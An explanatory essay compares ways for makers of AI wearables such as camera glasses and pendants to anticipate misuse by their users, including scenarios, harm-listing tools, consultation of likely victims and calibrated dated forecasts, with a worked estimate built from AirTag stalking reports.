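An AI wearable is a body-worn device, such as glasses or a pendant, that sends what its camera or microphone picks up to an AI system. It can record bystanders, as camera glasses do, and its maker can change its functions with a software update. Sales are hard to predict. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites market research showing that shipments of smart glasses without displays rose by 210% from 2023 to 2024 and more than doubled in 2025. AI pins and pendants have sold far fewer. Humane, a start-up, launched a $699 AI Pin in April 2024, had reportedly shipped only about 10,000 by that August, and shut the service down in February 2025. Always-listening devices may still reach many more people, because in 2025 Amazon bought the maker of the Bee wristband and Meta bought the maker of the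 Limitless pendant.

A company planning a new AI wearable can write scenarios, use software that lists possible harms, consult likely victims, study past incidents, or estimate the probability that specific events will happen by a set date. Only the probability estimates can be scored for accuracy once the outcomes are known.

### Writing scenarios

A scenario is a short story about a possible future that starts from present conditions. In one scenario, a man gives his girlfriend an AI pendant and sets it up under his own account. She wears it to work, and in the evening he reads the summaries of her conversations. Each step gives the designers something to check, such as whether the pendant notifies its wearer about who can read the summaries.

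Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, reviewed 59 papers from the previous decade that used scenarios to explore new technologies. Only ten mainly tried to anticipate threats. More often, researchers wanted to learn what people needed or valued. Barnett and colleagues write that scenarios "do not predict the future" but help people think about uncertainty. They recorded who wrote and who evaluated each set of scenarios, but reported no comparison with later events. A participant in one of the reviewed studies said customers would love the method because it was so specific. This appeal is a good reason to expect companies to use scenarios, but it isn't evidence that the scenarios are accurate.

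Specific detail can make a forecast worse. A story with five steps, each 70% likely given the ones before, has a 17% chance of coming true, yet each added detail can make it seem more believable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break diplomatic relations for any reason. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break was. The second group gave a probability about three times as high. Scenarios are therefore better for discovering how a harm could happen than for judging how likely it is.

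### Software that lists harms

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for people who build products on language models. The developer types the instructions for the model, and the tool finds news reports of incidents involving similar products. A language model then suggests how the product might be used or misused, whom each use might affect, and how it might harm them. The developer can edit these suggestions and add others.

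In a study of 42 people at a large technology company, participants listed about four more harms with the Farsight tool than with a standard guide, which combined Microsoft's instructions for thinking about harm with a list of harm types. Seven raters then judged how likely and how severe the harms were, and found no significant difference between the tools. But the raters barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues conclude that the quality of the harms stayed the same, but the ratings are too inconsistent to support this and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

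The change in how participants thought is more encouraging, since misuse depends on people's motives. Before using any tool, most participants started by considering technical failures, such as a wrong summary. After using Farsight, more started by considering who would use the product and why, and more considered misuse.

Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) built BLIP, a searchable collection of harms that technology magazines had reported. They asked nine computer scientists to list the undesirable consequences of technologies in their own field. The scientists named about six from memory, four more after searching online, and another seven with BLIP. The last seven are impressive because all the scientists used BLIP after they had run out of ideas. But the extra time may explain some of those seven, since the study had no comparison group that spent it on something else.

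Neither team checked its participants' lists against later events. Pang and colleagues wrote that nobody had formally evaluated whether the earlier approaches they reviewed helped people anticipate consequences. A year earlier, in *Anticipating Unintended Consequences of Technology Using Insights from Creativity Support Tools*, Pang and Reinecke (2023) had criticized people for often assuming that such methods worked. They cited an interview study in which none of the 20 researchers used the methods routinely.

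A proper test would need many products that are about to go on sale. Half the design teams would use the tool, and every team would attach probabilities and dates to its list of predicted misuses and seal it. Two years later, judges who did not know which teams had used the tool would count the hits, misses and false alarms. Testing on old products would be quicker but misleading, because a language model that suggests stalking as a risk of the AirTag was probably trained on reports of AirTag stalking.

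### Consulting likely victims

Domestic violence advocates identified the AirTag's main weaknesses within days of its announcement. In a complaint that the Indianapolis television station WTHR published as *Apple Lawsuit*, the plaintiffs allege that advocates and technologists had urged Apple to rethink the product before its release. They say Apple dismissed these concerns and claimed that its safeguards made the tag "stalker proof".

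Barnett and colleagues distinguish four levels of influence that consulted participants can have, from ranking or commenting on what researchers have written to sharing control of the whole project. The lowest level was the most common, accounting for 21 of the 59 papers, and only five papers reached the highest. A shelter worker who comments on a finished storyboard can correct its details, but if she writes the story herself, she may begin with a situation the company had not considered, such as a couple who share a phone.

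The makers of an AI pendant should consult people who live or work with a likely wearer, including abuse survivors, employees and carers. Makers of AI glasses should also consult shop workers and young women who have found videos of themselves online. Each group knows its own risks best, but does not always know how widespread they are. Shelter staff, for example, mostly meet victims who have sought help, so they cannot easily estimate how common a form of abuse is.

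Consultation also achieves little if the company ignores the advice. Facebook consulted a consumer group about its first camera glasses and then shipped them without the changes the group had recommended. Companies could reduce this problem by recording each recommendation, what they decided and why, so that others can later see which risks the company accepted.

### Learning from past incidents

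Developers sometimes repeat one another's mistakes. In 2015 Google software labelled Black people as gorillas, and in 2021 a Meta system labelled videos of Black men as primates. Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool*, blame such repetition partly on ignorance of earlier cases. They had a university class explore the database and add incidents to it, and the students then better understood how common and severe the harms were. But Feffer and colleagues measured awareness, so the study does not show that the students would predict new harms any better.

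Past incidents are most useful for suggesting specific questions about a new wearable, such as whether contractors will hear or see the recordings. A list of incidents is less helpful for forecasting harms that a new function makes possible, and it overrepresents dramatic cases, as press coverage does.

### Putting probabilities on dated questions

Forecasters are *calibrated* if events they rate as 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Experts are often poorly calibrated. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time (*Expert Political Judgment*, 2005).

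Practice on precise questions helps people forecast better. From 2011 to 2015, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers answered questions with deadlines in a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence. Volunteers given less than an hour's training in probability scored 6–11% better than untrained ones on the Brier score, a measure of accuracy that can also be used to grade forecasts of misuse. The best forecasters also tended to revise their answers often and in small steps.

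Volunteers were trained to begin with a reference class of comparable past cases. Kahneman learned the value of this while helping to write a school textbook in Israel. His team expected to finish in about two years, until one member recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished. The rest had taken at least seven years, and Kahneman's team took eight.

These results may not fully apply to forecasting misuse. Most of the tournament's questions concerned public events and closed within about a year, so forecasters soon learned whether they had been right. With secret recording they might not find out, because it may go undiscovered. There is good evidence for asking questions with set end dates and starting from comparable cases, but no good evidence that anyone can forecast secret recording well.

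| Method | What it produces | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | A story of how a harm could happen | Participants find it specific and useful | Detail can make unlikely events seem likely |
| Harm-listing software | A longer list of harms | Two small studies of what people listed | More false alarms, no probabilities |
| Consulting likely victims | Weaknesses seen from the victim's side | AirTag critics were mostly right | No estimate of scale; the company may ignore it |
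| Past incidents | Questions that earlier products raise | A classroom study of awareness | Misses new and unreported harms |
| Dated probabilities | Forecasts that events can score | Large tournaments on other subjects | Needs outcomes that somebody can observe |

The methods work best in sequence. The company can first identify possible harms by consulting victims, working through scenarios and reviewing past incidents, and then estimate the probability of the few that would change the device's design.

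### From tracker reports to glasses: an illustration

The following estimate illustrates the method and is not a reliable prediction. It starts with the more than 40,000 stalking reports that Apple received between April 2021 and April 2024, according to lawsuits covered by MacRumors. Calculating a rate from these reports requires the number of *device-years*, which is the number of tags in use multiplied by how long people used them.

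Apple has not published how many AirTags are in use, so the number has to be estimated from shipments. MacRumors' *AirTag Shipments Reportedly Grown Over Time, Making Second-Generation Model More Likely* (2022) gives analyst Ming-Chi Kuo's estimate that Apple shipped about 20 million AirTags in 2021 and 35 million in 2022. If Apple shipped them evenly over each period, the 2021 tags had been in use for about 2.67 years on average by the end of April 2024, and the 2022 tags for about 1.83 years. The total is about 117 million device-years, not counting any tags sold after 2022.

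Bluetooth SIG's *2024 Bluetooth® Market Update* (2024) forecast shipments of 115 million item finders across all brands in 2024. If all of them had been AirTags, and Apple had sold that many in each of the three years, 345 million tags would have been in use for an average of 1.5 years, giving an upper limit of about 518 million device-years. The true figure for shipped tags is almost certainly lower.

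| Assumption | Device-years | Reports per million device-years |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AirTags in Kuo's estimates | 117 million | About 340 |
| 115 million AirTags a year | 518 million | About 77 |

Tags that lie in drawers would raise both rates. If half were idle, for example, the rates would double.

EssilorLuxottica sold more than seven million pairs of camera glasses in 2025. If people use seven million pairs for a year and report misuse at the same rate as for AirTags, the maker will receive between about 540 and 2,400 reports. But glasses differ from tags in at least three ways, so a forecaster has to multiply this estimate by three factors. The figures below are guesses.

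| Factor, compared with AirTags | Why glasses differ | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse per device | Glasses cost more and the wearer has to be present, but one wearer can film many people in a day | 0.3 | 10 |
| Share of victims who find out | No alert reaches the victim's phone, though some see the glasses or find the video online | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Share of those who tell the maker | The victim may not know the brand or how to contact the company | 0.1 | 1 |

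The maker would receive 0.16 reports a year, or about one every six years, with every figure at its lowest, and about 7,000 a year with every figure at its highest. This range spans more than four orders of magnitude, mostly because the low and high figures for motive and detection are so far apart, so a better count of AirTags would barely narrow it.

The guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Suppose each range, including the one for the tracker rate, has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The ranges span 0.64, 1.52, 1.48 and 1 powers of ten. Their combined span is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 2.43 powers of ten, rather than their sum, 4.64. That gives a 90% range of about 2 to 560 reports a year, with a middle value of 34.

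By September 2026, one French child-protection group alone had received about thirty reports of secret filming with glasses, all from a single country, which is already a reason to raise that estimate. However, victims may be more willing to contact a charity than a manufacturer.

Illegal filming in South Korea provides another check from a different reference class. Police there recorded more than 6,000 cases in 2017, when the country had roughly 50 million phones. That is about 120 cases per million phones, or 840 for seven million. This falls within the unadjusted range from trackers, but the agreement is partly luck, since police cases differ from reports to a company and some offenders used hidden cameras.

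For a pendant, phone recordings of private conversations would probably be a better reference class than trackers. Sales matter even more than the choice of reference class. If people had used 10,000 pendants for a year and reported misuse at the highest AirTag rate, they would have made only three or four reports.

### Five questions about Google's glasses

Google's new glasses are due to go on sale on 10 December 2026, so forecasts made now would predate the launch. The probabilities below are rough judgements meant to show what a checkable forecast looks like.

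| Question | Deadline | Who or what settles it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will buyers have bought at least one million pairs? | 31 December 2027 | IDC or Counterpoint Research, two market research firms | 55% |
| Will prosecutors in France, Britain or the United States charge anyone over filming with these glasses? | 31 December 2027 | A prosecutor's statement, or a Reuters, AP or AFP report that names the brand | 15% |
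| Will anyone sell a product or service that lets the glasses film while their light is off or hidden? | 31 December 2027 | 404 Media, WIRED or 9to5Google, after testing it | 65% |
| Will Google release a feature that summarises the wearer's day from continuous sound or images? | 31 December 2027 | Google's help pages | 40% |
| Will Google receive more than ten bystander reports of misuse per million pairs in use during 2027? | 31 December 2028 | A count from Google or a court filing; void if neither appears | 45% |

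The sales question comes first because low sales would mean the other questions had not been fairly tested. Google has well-known partners, but its first glasses failed. Gao and colleagues report that IDC expects annual shipments of glasses without displays only to double between 2026 and 2030.

The probability of criminal charges is low because there are few pairs at first and some prosecutors tend not to name the brand, not because secret filming is unlikely.

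The question about the light concerns a safeguard failure. People already sell ways around the light on Meta's glasses, but Google plans tamper detection and will have fewer customers to attract sellers. The question's wording has to deal with cases like the AirTag silencer, an accessory that was withdrawn by its maker after criticism, as Mendes reported. An announced product therefore counts only if one of the named outlets has tested it.

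The question about daily summaries concerns a feature that would be added later in software. The Bee wristband summarises its wearer's day from sound, Siri Recap does much the same on Apple's newest watches, and Meta has worked on glasses that record continuously. But Google may decide that such a feature would undermine its promises to bystanders.

The last probability is based on the tracker estimate. Its middle value of 34 reports for seven million pairs is about five per million, and the bell curve gives a 34% chance of more than ten per million. The French reports suggest that 34% is too low, so the table lists 45%.

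Five questions are too few to show whether a forecaster is any good. Even if all five probabilities were perfectly calibrated, the expected Brier score would be 0.22, barely better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. A company would need dozens of such questions across several products.

### What a maker could do with the answers

A forecast helps a maker most if the maker has decided in advance what it will do about it. A simple rule is to make a change when

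p × s × L > C

where p is the probability of the harm, L the loss if it happens, s the share of that loss the change would prevent, and C the cost of the change. Suppose a more robust recording light costs $3 million and would prevent half the harm from tampering. At a probability of 65%, the change is worth making if tampering would otherwise cause more than about $9 million in harm. Much of that harm falls on people who never bought the glasses. A company that counts only its own fines and lost sales will therefore act too late.

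After launch, the maker needs a threshold for misuse reports high enough to avoid reacting to chance. If it expects five reports a year from a million pairs, it has about a 3% chance of receiving ten or more by luck alone. If the true rate is three times as high, that chance rises to 93%. Ten reports in a year would therefore be a reasonable trigger for a public review of the design. A single report of a serious assault should also prompt a review.

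These methods work only if bystanders can report misuse. Anyone who finds an AirTag can hold a phone to it and read its serial number, which the police can use to ask Apple about the owner. Someone who notices a stranger filming with glasses has no such number. The maker could offer a form that requires no account and asks for the time, the place and a link to any video. The original video file may contain the camera's model, but social media sites often remove that information. Reports can be mistaken or malicious, so the maker should respond to a single report by investigating rather than by disabling the glasses.

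A yearly survey would show how much misuse the reporting form misses. If the maker estimated from the survey that 20,000 people had caught someone secretly filming them with the glasses, but had received only 40 reports, then about one in 500 of those people had reported it. Without the survey, the maker might think misuse had risen when reports had increased only because the form was better publicised.

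The maker should also make a new forecast before each major update and keep the old ones unchanged, so that nobody can rewrite a bad guess later. For example, a feature that summarises the whole day would change the tracker estimate. A jealous husband could learn what his wife had said without listening to hours of audio, which would make recording her more tempting. If the upper guess for misuse per device rose from 10 to 30, the middle estimate for seven million pairs would rise from 34 reports a year to about 59. The maker would then have a reason to change the feature before releasing it, for instance by leaving out other people's speech, to bring the forecast back down.
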